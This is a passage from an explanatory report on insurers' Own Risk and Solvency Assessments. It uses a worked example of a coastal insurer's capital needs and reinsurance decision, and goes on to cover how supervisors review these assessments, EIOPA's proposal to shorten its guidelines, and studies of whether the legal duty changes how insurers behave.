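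√(72² + 70² + 20² + 2 × 0.4 × 72 × 70 + 2 × 0.25 × 72 × 20 + 2 × 0.5 × 70 × 20) + 18 ≈ 147.

If the staff had forgotten the counterparty risk, they would have reported 144 and a ratio of 125%.

The reinsurance lowers the own funds needed to meet the limit by 23, from 199 to 176. Suppose that it costs 2 more in premiums than it pays back in an average year, and that shareholders expect a return of 10%. The insurer then pays about 9% a year for the own funds it no longer needs, slightly less than shareholders would want. The difference is small, and reinsurance could become the more expensive option after a bad storm season, when reinsurers raise their prices. New own funds would also protect the insurer against losses unrelated to storms. The board chooses the reinsurance, mainly because it deals with the risk that caused the problem.

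The SCR would not have prompted this decision. Own funds were 139% of the SCR. Even if the board had applied its 120% limit to the SCR, the insurer would have needed only 155, leaving 25 to spare.

The reinsurance does not fix the business plan, however. Its cost reduces the planned growth in own funds from 5 to 3 a year, while the capital need still grows by 6%.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
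|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 180 | 183 | 186 | 189 |
| Own need with reinsurance | 147.0 | 155.8 | 165.2 | 175.1 |
| Ratio | 122% | 117% | 113% | 108% |

The insurer would break its limit again within a year, so the directors send the plan back. If profits stayed the same, the insurer could keep to 120% by growing at only about 2.3% a year. It could also keep growing at 6% and retain about 7 more of its profits each year, which would cut an annual dividend of 10 to about 3. The sales director would dislike the slower growth, and shareholders would dislike the dividend cut. The board settles on growth of 4%, which would allow a dividend of a little under 7. Without the ORSA, the directors wouldn't have known that they had to compromise, though choosing the best compromise is a commercial judgement that they can't make from the ORSA.

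### Decisions and shocks between annual assessments

EIOPA gives examples of the significant changes that call for an extra assessment but sets no thresholds, so the insurer has to choose its own triggers and describe them in its ORSA policy. Numerical triggers are harder to avoid than a phrase such as "a material deterioration in markets", which lets managers decide each time that the latest fall was not material.

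With its new reinsurance, the coastal insurer has less than 4 above its limit. Its government bonds lose about 6 for each percentage point rise in yields, so a rise of 0.6 points would take it down to the 120% limit if nothing else changed. A trigger at a rise of half a point would give the board some warning. Other triggers could be a lower credit rating for a main reinsurer, the loss of the main broker, or storm claims above a set amount. In its pandemic statement, EIOPA similarly listed material changes in market or credit risk, in the results of the most affected lines of business, and in products or strategy.

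EIOPA allows an extra assessment to cover only the areas affected by a change. Bond yields can move by half a percentage point in a few months, and if every such move led to a full ORSA, the staff would do little else and the directors would soon stop reading the results. After a rise in yields, the coastal insurer could instead revalue its bonds, recalculate the ratio and send the board one page. The PRA also describes an "ORSA dashboard", which follows the structure of the ORSA report but shows current figures in charts and tables. Some boards have used one to revisit their earlier decisions.

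Insurers and supervisors disagree about what should happen when a firm breaks its own limit. According to EIOPA, an insurer should work out how to improve its position if stress tests show its solvency ratio falling below its own target. Insurance Europe objected in *Solvency II* that limits firms set for themselves have no basis in the regulation, and that the trigger should be the SCR. It also feared that common guidance would draw insurers' attention away from risks specific to them. The concern about guidance is the stronger objection, since Article 45 does refer to the insurer's approved risk tolerance limits, though it doesn't say what must follow a breach. A limit is of little use if the board does nothing when the insurer breaks it, but if supervisors treated every breach as a failure, boards would learn to set lower limits.

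Insurers need to analyse a major acquisition both before and after deciding on it. Selvaggi told Financier Worldwide that insurers aren't always equipped to update the ORSA efficiently for an acquisition, because rerunning an internal model can be very slow and costly. A rough calculation is often enough to begin with. Suppose the coastal insurer could buy a small competitor with own funds of 20 for 30. Solvency II values the 10 of goodwill at zero, so the buyer's own funds would fall from 180 to 170. If underwriting risk rose from 70 to 80 and the other risks stayed the same, the buyer's own capital need would be 155.5, and its ratio of own funds to that need would be 109%.

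This estimate ignores the competitor's investments and the difficulty of merging two claims systems, both of which would probably make the ratio worse. The directors can already see that they would need more own funds or a lower price. If the rough answer had been 121%, they would have needed a more accurate calculation before agreeing to anything. A purchase would change the insurer's risk profile, so the insurer would have to carry out an extra assessment with the competitor's actual data.

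### Signs of box-ticking inside a firm

An insurer can follow all these steps on paper without the assessment affecting how its directors understand risk or make decisions. Insiders can look for several signs of this box-ticking, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The board has never changed an assumption | Staff consult directors before writing the first draft | Earlier drafts and notes of meetings |
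| The results always support the plan | The insurer has far more own funds than it needs | Changes to the inputs in years when the margin was thin |
| Decisions cite the ORSA only afterwards | Directors discussed the analysis earlier, and somebody added the reference later | Dates of the analysis and the decision |
| The same actions appear every year | The work takes several years | Whether a named person reports progress |

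Results that always support the plan deserve the closest look, because staff can produce them without making up any numbers. The coastal insurer's staff could have favored the plan in each of their four adjustments to the formula, for instance by assuming that bond yields would rise by one and a half percentage points instead of two.

| | Staff's figure | Lower figure they could defend |
|---|---|---|
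| Underwriting risk | 95 | 88 |
| Market risk | 72 | 69 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Operational risk | 18 | 14 |
| Own need | 165.9 | 149.0 |
| Own funds as % of own need | 108% | 121% |

With the lower figures, the insurer would have met its limit without buying reinsurance. Each change looks small, and a director who questioned only one would get a reasonable answer.

The board's limit creates this temptation. Once a high figure can lead the board to cancel a dividend or slow the company's growth, managers have a reason to keep it low, even though it sets no legal requirement. The board can protect itself by fixing the main assumptions before it sees the results and by asking for a list of every change since last year, with its effect on the total. If there are five changes and all of them lower the need in a year when the margin was thin, the directors should ask why.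 They should be just as suspicious of their own motives if they want to lower the limit from 120% to 105% in the same year.

References to the ORSA in board papers are weaker evidence of use because they are so easy to add. *A practical approach to meeting ORSA feedback suggestions for insurers*, by the consultancy Barnett Waddingham, says that mentioning the ORSA in board minutes can help to demonstrate that the board owns it. The paper also recommends that boards refer to the ORSA when they make decisions. But a company secretary could add the mentions to the minutes without any director having referred to the ORSA in making a decision.

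Clarke and colleagues suggest listing the actions and decisions that came directly from recent ORSAs. If there are none, they think the process has probably become stale. In their experience, many Irish insurers have bought reinsurance or managed their capital differently because of the ORSA, but fewer have made strategic decisions as a direct result. They think this is partly because the assessment focuses more on threats to solvency than on opportunities. The list is easy to draw up, but an insurer could fill it with minor actions that almost nobody would oppose, such as watching a risk more closely.

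A sharper test is whether the board can name a result that would have changed its decision. The coastal insurer's board can do so exactly. The insurer's own funds of 180 are 120% of 150, so the board would not have changed its reinsurance if its own need had been 150 or less. With the other inputs unchanged, a need of 150 would have required underwriting risk of about 77, well below the staff's range of 88 to 102. A board that can't name any such result, even roughly, probably didn't use the assessment.

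Directors can answer the question even if the assessment didn't change their decision. Suppose the insurer had own funds of 260 and the same need of 165.9. Its ratio would be 157%, and the need would have to rise above 217 before the ratio broke the limit. The directors would be right to keep the plan under any plausible result, but they would have learned how much room they had and could still give 217 as their answer. The question also works for risks without a number, such as the main broker. The directors could say that they would delay an expansion if the broker refused to sign for another two years.

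Directors can invent an answer afterwards, so it is worth much more if they write it down before the results arrive. Even then, they can choose a threshold so extreme that no result will ever reach it. They may also have had several reasons for a decision. If reinsurance was cheap that autumn, the coastal insurer might have bought more of it anyway, and not even its directors could be sure how much the ORSA contributed.

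The question may also miss some of the ORSA's effect, because that effect can come before a plan reaches the board. A manager who knows that the staff will test every plan against the limit may never propose growing by 15%. The board then sees a sensible plan and approves it unchanged, although the ORSA has already influenced what the manager proposed.

A long run of unchanged plans is more informative than one unchanged plan, but how much more depends on how often a useful assessment would change the plan. If it would do so in one year out of three, and the years are independent, the chance of ten unchanged plans in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. If it would do so in only one year out of ten, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten unchanged plans would therefore be a bad sign at the coastal insurer, which has almost no room above its limit, but would mean very little at a company with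 own funds of 260.

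## How supervisors judge whether the assessment is real

The coastal insurer's supervisor wasn't at the September meeting where the board chose to buy reinsurance, and it learns about that meeting from documents the staff wrote knowing a supervisor might read them. It can check from the ORSA report alone whether the insurer covered the required subjects, but it has to compare the report with other evidence and question people to find out whether the figures affected what the directors did.

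### Comparing the report with other evidence

Supervisors often start with a checklist of the legal requirements, according to the IAIS's July 2026 note. This catches a missing stress test or a report that nobody signed, but an insurer can satisfy every item with an assessment it never used.

A check for consistency is more demanding. The supervisor compares the report's figures with the insurer's accounts and regulatory returns, and examines how the insurer projected its balance sheet. Suppose the coastal insurer's ORSA assumes growth of 4% a year, as the board agreed, but its sales targets add up to 7%. At 4%, its own need would rise from €147 million to about €165 million in three years, and it would need own funds of about €198 million to stay at its 120% limit. At 7%, its need would be €180 million, and the same own funds would cover only 110% of it. The supervisor can find this mismatch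 without judging the insurer's estimate of storm risk. Either the board doesn't know about the targets or the ORSA describes a plan the insurer isn't following.

The supervisor can also ask whether the planned actions match the risks. The IAIS gives the example of a small non-life insurer with a solvency ratio of 180%, above its own target of 150%. The insurer rates extreme weather as a high risk and can get only limited reinsurance, and a shock to its claims would cut the ratio to 90%. It plans to expand into other regions and upgrade its computer systems. The upgrade deals with a risk it rates as medium. Expansion might spread the weather risk, but it would also use up capital. Neither action replaces the missing reinsurance, and a supervisor who looked only at the ratio and the target would miss this problem.

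Supervisors can compare successive reports to see whether an insurer reconsiders its risks each year. Some could require the insurer to submit the new report with tracked changes, as the IAIS suggests. If the insurer had entered a new market and only the dates and totals had changed, the supervisor would have good reason to ask questions. But a firm whose business is the same can sensibly reuse its text, and staff who know that the supervisor looks at the changes can reword a few paragraphs. In its 2021 review, the Central Bank of Ireland made a better comparison, one that rewording can't affect, by checking firms' old projections against what later happened.

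Supervisors can compare an insurer with others of similar size, complexity and business. They look at which risks each firm ranks highest, which stress tests it runs and whether the tests match the risks. Suppose five insurers on the same coast estimate that a one-in-200-year storm would cost them between 2.0% and 2.4% of the value of the houses they insure, and a sixth estimates 1.1%. The sixth may insure sturdier houses or have a bad model. The comparison can't show which, but it gives the supervisor a reason to ask. It also can't reveal an error that all six share, for instance because they all bought the same storm model.

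Interviews are harder for an insurer to prepare for than document reviews. A supervisor could ask a non-executive director, without the risk staff in the room, why the storm estimate is 95 and what the board would have done if it had been 75. The director could rehearse the first answer but probably not the answers to follow-up questions. The IAIS reports that such meetings make insurers pay more attention to the ORSA, and that firms which at first treat it as a compliance exercise engage more deeply once their boards have to take part. These are supervisors' impressions of their own work, and the note contains no measurements to support them.

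After the review, the supervisor sends the insurer a letter about the strengths and weaknesses of its ORSA and any required changes, and keeps a more detailed memo for itself. The supervisor can start the following year's review by checking whether the insurer made those changes.

These judgments depend on the reviewers. The IAIS warns that supervisory staff may not fully understand the purpose of an ORSA, which leads to inconsistent reviews. It also warns that reports tailored to each insurer are long and hard to compare. A reviewer with 20 such reports and little training will probably rely on the checklist.

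### Who does the review in Europe and the United States

National supervisors in Europe follow EIOPA's guidelines on the supervisory review process. EIOPA issued the original 42 guidelines in 2015. In February, EIOPA (2026) revised them, adding sections on business model analysis, joint on-site inspections, early intervention and planning for recovery before a crisis. Under the guidelines, supervisors should also consider sustainability, IT and cyber risks.

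Business model analysis may help most with the ORSA because it gives the supervisor an independent picture of how a firm makes money. A supervisor studying the coastal insurer's sales would soon find that one broker brings in a third of new customers. If the ORSA didn't mention the broker, the supervisor would know that the insurer had either missed a material risk or left it out. A supervisor who started with the ORSA might never think to ask about brokers.

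In the United States, a group's lead state reviews the ORSA Summary Report and shares its analysis with the other states where the group has insurers. A group with companies in 12 states therefore gets one review instead of 12, but the other 11 states depend on how well the lead state read the report. NAIC guidance divides the work between financial analysts, who read the report each year, and examiners, who test on site whether the company manages its risks as the report describes. States generally have to examine an insurer at least once every five years, so a department may receive several reports before an examiner tests one.

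Under the NAIC's ORSA manual, regulators may reward an insurer that has a robust risk management framework by examining it less often or in less depth. This makes good use of examiners' time if the framework is as good as it looks. But if an analyst relies too much on a well-written report, the lighter examination makes it less likely that anyone will find out the report is wrong. Examiners could guard against this by picking a few of the most impressive reports at random and testing them fully.

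### What 93 insurers told their supervisor

The Isle of Man, a British Crown dependency outside the EU, has its own ORSA rules in a corporate governance code. Its supervisor, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority, reviewed how non-life insurers followed them between September 2023 and February 2024, and published the results in its *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024). It received questionnaires from 93 insurers and chose ten, based on risk, for a desk-based review of further documents. It classes these firms as low-impact and supervises them mainly through such reviews.

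| What the insurer said about its ORSA | Share of insurers |
|---|---|
| The board steered it, challenged the results and approved the report | 100% |
| It links the firm's risks and risk appetite to its capital needs | 99% |
| It includes forward-looking stress tests and scenarios | 98% |
| It assesses whether risk management is adequate | 72% |
| It includes a reverse stress test | 71% |
| It considers extra capital or other resources for the firm's economic capital needs | 52% |
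| It looks only one year ahead | 53% |

Nearly every insurer said yes to the general questions, but far fewer said yes to questions about a particular piece of work. The unanimous answer about boards is the least informative, because an insurer is unlikely to tell its supervisor that its directors challenged nothing.

The second and sixth rows are hard to reconcile. Almost all the insurers said they had linked their risks to their capital needs, yet 48% hadn't considered what extra resources those needs might require. Some may have had good reason to think the regulatory minimum was enough. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority seems to have suspected that others had adopted the regulator's figure, because it reminded insurers that the SCR is no substitute for assessing their own risks.

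Insurers' reasons for their time horizons are more revealing than the horizons themselves. The island's code requires a period appropriate to the insurer's risks and business planning. Some of the insurers that looked one year ahead explained that they planned their business a year at a time or had no meaningful information beyond 12 months. Others cited only the code. Another 26% of insurers looked three years ahead, and most of them also cited only the code. Because insurers cited the code for both horizons, it can't fully explain either choice. The authority told insurers to document a "real and valid rationale" and to consider whether any modifications they relied on were appropriate.

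Capital targets raise a similar doubt. Most of the insurers (88%) aimed for a specific ratio above 100% of the SCR, and a significant number had chosen 150%. Insurers that had each worked out their own capital need would be unlikely to arrive so often at the same round number, though that target may suit many of them.

All the insurers that had to compare their risks with the assumptions behind the SCR reported no material deviation. Insurers in licence class 12 were exempt from the comparison. The reports may be accurate, since small firms with simple risks may fit the formula well. One would also expect this result from firms that had little to gain from finding a deviation and might have to hold more capital if they did. The authority suggested that the head of the actuarial function could help produce a more detailed analysis.

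Most of the published figures are the insurers' own answers, so they probably make the assessments look better than they were. A firm that ran a poor stress test can still report that it ran one, but a firm has little reason to say falsely that it ran none. The 29% without a reverse stress test and the 48% that considered no extra resources are therefore firmer evidence than any of the high percentages. However, both figures come from small insurers on one island and may not apply to large European groups, which have bigger risk departments and closer supervision.

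### Making an insurer improve a weak assessment

The Isle of Man's code lists reverse stress tests among the methods that an ORSA must include where "adequate and appropriate", and 29% of insurers had not done one. In its public report, the Isle of Man Financial Services Authority suggested that insurers define what business failure would mean for them and then work out how it would affect their capital and liquidity. Advice was a proportionate response for small firms, some of which could have argued that the test wasn't appropriate for them.

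If advice fails, Article 36 of Solvency II allows European supervisors to require an insurer to remedy weaknesses they find in a review. In exceptional cases, they can also impose a capital add-on for serious governance failings. They may still find it hard to prove that an ORSA is weak. Suppose the supervisor thinks the coastal insurer's underwriting figure should be 110 and the insurer has documented its reasons for 95. The insurer commits no offence by misjudging storm risk. If the supervisor could punish it for its estimate, the insurer would adopt the supervisor's figure the following year, and the assessment would no longer be its own.

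Supervisors can prove failures of process much more easily than bad estimates. They can show that the insurer filed late, omitted liquidity or never put the results before its board. They would also have a good case under the use test if the minutes showed that the board agreed on 3 March to buy a competitor and staff first calculated the effect on capital on 20 April. Late filing is easier to act on than a bad estimate, even though the estimate is likely to do policyholders more harm. The American model law has the same bias, since its only fine is for late filing.

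A supervisor can partly avoid this problem by using the ORSA as evidence about the firm's governance. If the coastal insurer's directors can't explain the storm figure, the supervisor can require better information for the board, training or a new head of risk, without deciding what the right figure is.

Harsh penalties could also make the reports less useful. The IAIS considers it critical that insurers can disclose emerging risks and solvency projections without fearing punitive action. A sensible supervisor would therefore be lenient towards an insurer that reports a problem and strict towards one that hides it. But insurers can't always tell in advance how they will be treated, and if one firm suffers for its honesty, several others may become more cautious about what they disclose.

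### Detailed or loose expectations

The supervisor's main dilemma is how much to prescribe. If it sets detailed expectations, it can compare reports and point to the paragraph a firm ignored, but firms will copy the supervisor's wording. Loose expectations let a firm develop its own view, but a firm without one can submit almost anything, and the supervisor will struggle to say which rule it broke. EIOPA's original ORSA guidelines leaned towards the looser approach. According to Insurance Post's *Eiopa urges insurers to use ORSA guidelines*, they focused on what the ORSA should achieve rather than how to perform it.

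The IAIS describes three approaches that supervisors take to templates. Some prescribe no template because the report is the insurer's self-assessment. Some provide one at first, especially for small insurers, and withdraw it as reports improve. Others introduce templates after several years, again mainly for small insurers, to get more data and less prose. A template can show an inexperienced insurer what an assessment involves. Without one, the insurer may pay a consultant to write the whole report. The IAIS notes that insurers often outsource their first reports, which can stop them from developing their own expertise. But an insurer that has used a template for several years may keep limiting its thinking to the template's categories after the supervisor withdraws it.

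A compromise is to standardise part of the assessment. The supervisor could ask every insurer what a specified storm would cost it, and also ask each to describe the event it fears most and explain why. It could compare the answers to the first question directly and use the second to see how each firm thinks about risk. The IAIS similarly recommends that insurers add their own scenarios to any that the supervisor prescribes. The supervisor would need to read the second answer more closely, because a firm that had not considered its own risks could resubmit the specified storm with a slightly higher wind speed.

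Publishing examples of good practice creates a related problem. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority told insurers that a good report is concise, avoids vague statements and summarises the outcome of the board's challenges. This advice is useful, but once it is published, such a summary is weaker evidence of an active board, because an insurer may include one just to follow the advice. Supervisors can't keep all their criteria secret, since firms are entitled to know what the law expects of them, but they can keep changing their interview questions.

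### EIOPA's proposal to delete guidelines

EIOPA's April 2026 proposal moves Europe somewhat towards looser expectations. EIOPA aims to shorten its Solvency II guidelines by at least 25% where possible, and had already shortened nine other sets, most of them by much more. The new proposal covers 13 sets, including those on the ORSA and governance. EIOPA also considered adding or amending guidelines, but found no major gaps that needed immediate action.

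According to Hadjistyllis, it gave two reasons for the deletions: either the revised law already covers the point, or firms and supervisors already follow the practice. The first reason is sound where the law does duplicate the guideline. For example, the 2025 directive now requires an annual ORSA, so a guideline with the same requirement adds little.

The second reason is more doubtful. The Actuarial Association of Europe questioned EIOPA's argument that some guidelines are "common sense" or describe practices that are "already well integrated". It thought these practices could erode without the guidelines, as supervisory staff change and memories fade. This was a general objection, not evidence that actuaries oppose the ORSA deletions in particular. The association did not comment on the ORSA guidelines, and for many of the other sets it either had no comments or thought the changes well-founded.

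Some insurers had complained before 2016 that the ORSA guidelines were too detailed, but Insurance Europe warned EIOPA against applying its reduction target mechanically. It pointed out that firms would have to review their internal policies and documents, and might have to write off what they had already spent on compliance. Besides its request about the ORSA's link to strategic decisions, it asked for the assessment to stay focused on substance. Firms that are used to a rule may prefer keeping it to guessing what each national supervisor will expect without it.

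Shortening the guidelines can create more work for insurers. One guideline on deferred taxes, now proposed for deletion, lets supervisors allow insurers to leave certain tax assets out of a calculation when proving that the assets qualify would be too burdensome. Insurance Europe and the Actuarial Association of Europe both objected to the deletion. The association argued that the detailed EU regulation doesn't appear to give supervisors the same discretion.

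EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) closed for comments on 8 July 2026. A week later, EIOPA (2026) published eight other sets of guidelines and draft technical standards to complete its work on the Solvency II review. They include new guidelines on correcting weaknesses in liquidity risk management, so supervisors are gaining text on some subjects while losing it on others.

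Supervisors could test the actuaries' warning after the shorter guidelines take effect in January 2027. They will have ORSA reports from before and after the change, and could check whether firms still do what the deleted guidelines asked for. Because the directive changes on the same date, a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. A better test would compare practices that lost their guideline with similar ones that kept it. If only the first group declined over several years, the guidelines had influenced firms more than EIOPA thought.

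### Building a capital formula from insurers' assessments

Europe introduced the ORSA alongside a detailed capital formula. The IAIS note describes another approach, mainly for emerging and developing economies that don't yet have a risk-based capital regime, in which the supervisor introduces the ORSA first, in stages, and uses what it learns to design the formula. This gives insurers and supervisors time to gather data and train staff before capital requirements depend on the results.

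The IAIS explains how a supervisor can use each part of the ORSA to design the formula. The supervisor can use the risks that insurers identify to help decide which ones to include, and their estimates to help decide where the largest charges belong. It can use their stress tests to help set the size of the shocks, and their capital targets to see what level of solvency the industry thinks appropriate. It can also see which kinds of reinsurance and hedging insurers use and decide how much credit to give for them.

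The supervisor has to be selective about which stress tests to use, because insurers run them for different purposes. The coastal insurer's stormy year with high inflation would cost it €45 million, less than a third of what it thinks it could lose in a one-in-200 year. A supervisor who mistook that scenario for a one-in-200 event would set the charge far too low. The IAIS therefore advises supervisors to use only scenarios that match the severity they are aiming for.

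This use of the ORSA partly restores the incentive to understate risk, which Solvency II tried to remove by not letting an insurer's own figure set its capital requirement. The incentive is weaker here because an insurer's estimate would influence its own requirement only through a formula that applies to the whole market. If the supervisor simply averaged the estimates of 50 insurers of equal size, one that understated its risk by 10% would lower the average by 0.2%. With five insurers, it would lower the average by 2%, and each might reasonably guess that the other four would also understate their risk. Some of the markets the IAIS has in mind are small, so their supervisors would need to check the estimates against actual claims.

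Peru ran its first ORSA pilot in 2024. Insurers calculated their baseline capital needs with the supervisor's standard risk-based model and adjusted some of its shocks to suit their own risks. They also tested rises and falls in interest rates of one and two percentage points. In a separate "free" scenario, they could use internal models, which they applied mainly to spread risk. Insurers reported market risk and life insurance risk as the largest of the risks they quantified, and also highlighted business and reputational risk in words.

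The IAIS considers the supervisor's standard model highly beneficial because it made the reports consistent and comparable, and says that standard templates made them much easier to analyse. But the standard model limits what the Peruvian supervisor can learn about the right formula. If insurers use it to calculate their needs and get similar answers, the agreement may come from the model rather than from their risks. The supervisor can learn more from the shocks that insurers chose to adjust and from their own models of spread risk, because these required insurers to form their own view.

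## Whether compulsory self-assessment changes how insurers manage risk

A supervisor can sometimes establish that the coastal insurer's board bought reinsurance because of its ORSA. Even then, the legal duty may not have made the difference, since a careful board might have studied its storm risk anyway. Nobody can observe the same insurer with and without the duty, so researchers compare insurers that had it with others that didn't. Two theories of regulation suggest what they should find.

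### Learning or paperwork

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways for a government to control a risk. It can prescribe equipment or methods, set a limit on the result, or require firms to analyse their own operations and plan. They argue that the third suits industries where firms differ too much for a single method and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Insurance meets both conditions. A fleet insurer and a family-car insurer need different safeguards, and in an ordinary year nobody can see how either would cope with a one-in-200-year loss. An insurer also knows its business better than the regulator does, and a duty to analyse it should bring together knowledge scattered across the company. This helps the public only if what the insurer learns also gives it a reason to act in the public's interest.

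The rival theory is symbolic compliance. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures apart from the daily work. Krawiec (2003), a legal scholar, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that corporate compliance programmes can reduce a company's legal liability without reducing misconduct, so a company may want the programme and have little interest in whether it works. After the financial crisis, the accounting scholar Power (2009) wrote in *The risk management of nothing* that enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a firm's risks together instead of department by department, had come to consist largely of processes that an auditor could check.

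If the first theory is right, insurers that become subject to an ORSA should start to behave differently from similar insurers that don't, especially where managers previously knew least about their risks. If the second is right, they will produce more policies, committees and reports but take the same risks. Under both theories, insurers will say that they have an ORSA and that their boards value it, so we can't use those answers to tell which theory is right.

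### Pollution plans

The best early test of a planning duty comes from factories. By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to study their production and plan how to pollute less. Plants could generally choose whether to carry out their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% relative to the others, but the effect lasted only about six years.

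A 30% cut is large for a law that required only a plan, and hard to explain if the plans were mere paperwork. But the plants reported their own releases, so some of the reduction may have come from changes in how they measured or classified them. The effect may have faded because plants used up the cheap improvements while plants in other states caught up, or because planning turned into a routine that no longer produced ideas.

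Factories could also see the benefits of a change sooner than insurers can. A plant that wastes less solvent saves money within months, and its managers can measure the saving. An insurer that buys more storm reinsurance pays for it every year, but decades may pass before a storm leads to a claim.

### American insurers before and after the law

Researchers can make a similar comparison with the American ORSA, because states adopted it at different times, mostly between 2013 and 2017, and exempted smaller insurers. Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, used both features to study 139 listed insurers from 2007 to 2019. They measured a firm's risk by how much its share price fluctuated from month to month in the following year. After a state adopted the ORSA, this risk fell at covered insurers compared with the others.

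State regulators penalized insurers more often for mistreating customers, for instance by delaying claims or overcharging. This second outcome was the study's main focus.

| Share of insurers penalised in a given year | Before the ORSA | After the ORSA |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Exempt | 2.8% | 2.0% |

The rate rose by 12.2 percentage points among covered insurers and fell by 0.8 among exempt ones, a difference of 13 points. This comparison is crude because the exempt insurers were small and regulators rarely penalised them. The main estimate compares each insurer with its own past, with exempt insurers, and with insurers whose states had not yet acted. It also adjusts for size, profitability and other characteristics. The estimated increase is 6.4 points, about a fifth of the earlier rate.

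Hills and colleagues attribute the rise to what managers learned. Before the ORSA, managers had only a vague idea of what a violation might cost in fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and they were cautious. Once they had to assess the risk, many found they had overestimated it. The median fine in the sample was $15,000. One property insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared for its ORSA, rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood and low in impact.

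The coastal insurer's managers could make the same discovery. Suppose they consider paying €20 million of storm claims three months late. At 3% annual interest, the delay would earn €150,000. If they vaguely fear it would cost the company €300,000, they pay on time. If the risk department then estimates a one-in-ten chance of a €500,000 penalty and no lasting harm to the company's reputation, the expected cost is €50,000, and delay becomes profitable.

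Other results fit this explanation. The chance of a penalty rose by 11.3 percentage points among insurers with complicated businesses, judged by the length of their annual reports, and by 10.7 points among those that regulators had penalised before. The researchers found no effect among simpler firms or those with clean records, or for offences that bring an insurer no profit, such as breaches of workplace safety rules.

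Regulators might instead have become better at catching offences, perhaps because they now had the ORSA reports. Only an insurer's lead state receives its report, so the researchers compared penalties in that state with penalties in other states. Penalties rose more in the other states, and only that increase was statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence against better detection, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, which weakens the test. A better argument against improved detection is that the reports describe risks in broad terms and would rarely lead an examiner to a particular unpaid claim.

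The timing of the law also complicates the finding. Hills and colleagues count an insurer as covered from the year its lead state passed the law. Six states passed it in 2013, but Pooser and Walker note that the model law took effect and the first reports were due in 2015. In the earliest states, the fall in share price risk therefore began before anyone had filed a report. Insurers may well have prepared early, but large insurers in states that had not yet passed the law could also anticipate it, and the study uses such insurers for comparison.

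The study's size threshold is also approximate. It treats a listed company as covered if its total revenue is at least $500 million, so it would include a group with $700 million in premiums split equally between two insurers, which the model law exempts. Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they don't explain the result. The researchers also found that the rise in the chance of a penalty would remain significant even if covered and exempt insurers had drifted apart for unrelated reasons by 1.25 times as much as their largest drift before the law.

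The sample leaves out mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and have less to gain from treating them badly. It also leaves out AIG, MetLife and Prudential, which were under special federal scrutiny. Including these three companies gives similar results.

If the ORSA had been only paperwork, neither share price risk nor penalties should have changed, so the results favour the learning theory. They also show a weakness in it, because an ORSA assesses risks to the insurer, whose interests only partly match those of policyholders. Policyholders want the insurer to stay solvent, so they gain when it discovers that it is too exposed to storms, but they lose when it discovers that paying claims slowly saves money. The increase in penalties was concentrated among insurers whose share price risk had fallen, which may mean that managers made up for safer investments or underwriting by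 being harder on customers.

### Tax and share prices

*Do Enterprise Risk Assessments Affect Tax Aggressiveness?* (Krupa, 2024) uses the same law to study insurers' tax planning. An aggressive tax position saves money but may lead to a dispute with the tax authorities, bad publicity or other problems that the tax department isn't trained to judge. Insurers became significantly less aggressive after the ORSA applied to them. Krupa concludes that managers had underestimated these wider risks.

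Managers thus seem to have underestimated the risks of aggressive tax planning and overestimated those of mistreating customers. Both could easily be true, but an explanation that can account for a change in either direction is hard to refute. Krupa also worked on both studies, which rely on the same law and much the same method. Insurers may instead have become more cautious about tax because a regulator would now read about their risks. That would not explain the penalties, since firms that felt more closely watched should have received fewer.

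Eastman and Xu (2021), in *Market reactions to enterprise risk management adoption, incorporation by rating agencies*, looked instead at how investors reacted, using insurers' share prices around the main dates in the passage of the American model law. They calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that movements in the whole market don't explain. After November 2011, when it had become clearer that the law would pass, insurers that already had enterprise risk management gained on key dates and those without it lost.

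This shows that investors expected the law to affect profits, but not that they expected it to make insurers safer. The two groups of shares could have moved in opposite directions just because insurers without a risk management programme would have to pay for one, while their competitors already had theirs. Events that affect a whole industry on the same day are also hard to study, because any other news about insurers that day affects all the shares at once. Eastman and Xu used a statistical method that allows for shares moving together, but no statistical method can show what investors were thinking.

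### Insurers that chose to manage risk

There is more research on whether enterprise risk management benefits the firms that adopt it, and most of it concerns firms that did so voluntarily. Eastman and Xu list several conflicting results in an early draft of their 2015 study. Hoyt and Liebenberg studied 275 insurers from 1998 to 2005 and found that those with enterprise risk management were worth 20% more. Lin, Wen and Yu studied 105 firms from 2000 to 2007 and found that those with it were worth 5% less. Both teams measured value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets.

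Part of the problem is how researchers identify adopters. Both teams searched news reports and company filings for phrases such as "chief risk officer". This finds companies that talk about enterprise risk management, including those that adopted it only for show. Neel and Xu acknowledge that firms may adopt it as window dressing, and Lundqvist et al. (2016) describe adoption as ranging from superficial to comprehensive. Hills and colleagues point out that AIG had a formal programme before its losses in 2008. A keyword search would presumably have counted it as an adopter.

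Studies that measure the quality of a risk management programme find somewhat more evidence of a benefit. Farrell and Gallagher surveyed 225 firms and found that those with mature risk management were worth more. But McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, who used a rating agency's scores for 82 insurers, found no gain from moving beyond good traditional risk management. A rating agency may also give a high score to a company that was already well run.

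Comparing insurers that voluntarily adopt enterprise risk management with those that don't is misleading, mainly because well-run companies are probably more likely to adopt it. Imagine 100 insurers, of which 60 are well run and have a risk of 10 on some scale, while 40 are badly run and have a risk of 20. Suppose that 45 of the well-run insurers and ten of the badly run ones adopt enterprise risk management, and that it has no effect. The adopters would still have an average risk of about 11.8, compared with 16.7 for the others.

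| | Well run (risk 10) | Badly run (risk 20) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 45 | 10 | 11.8 |
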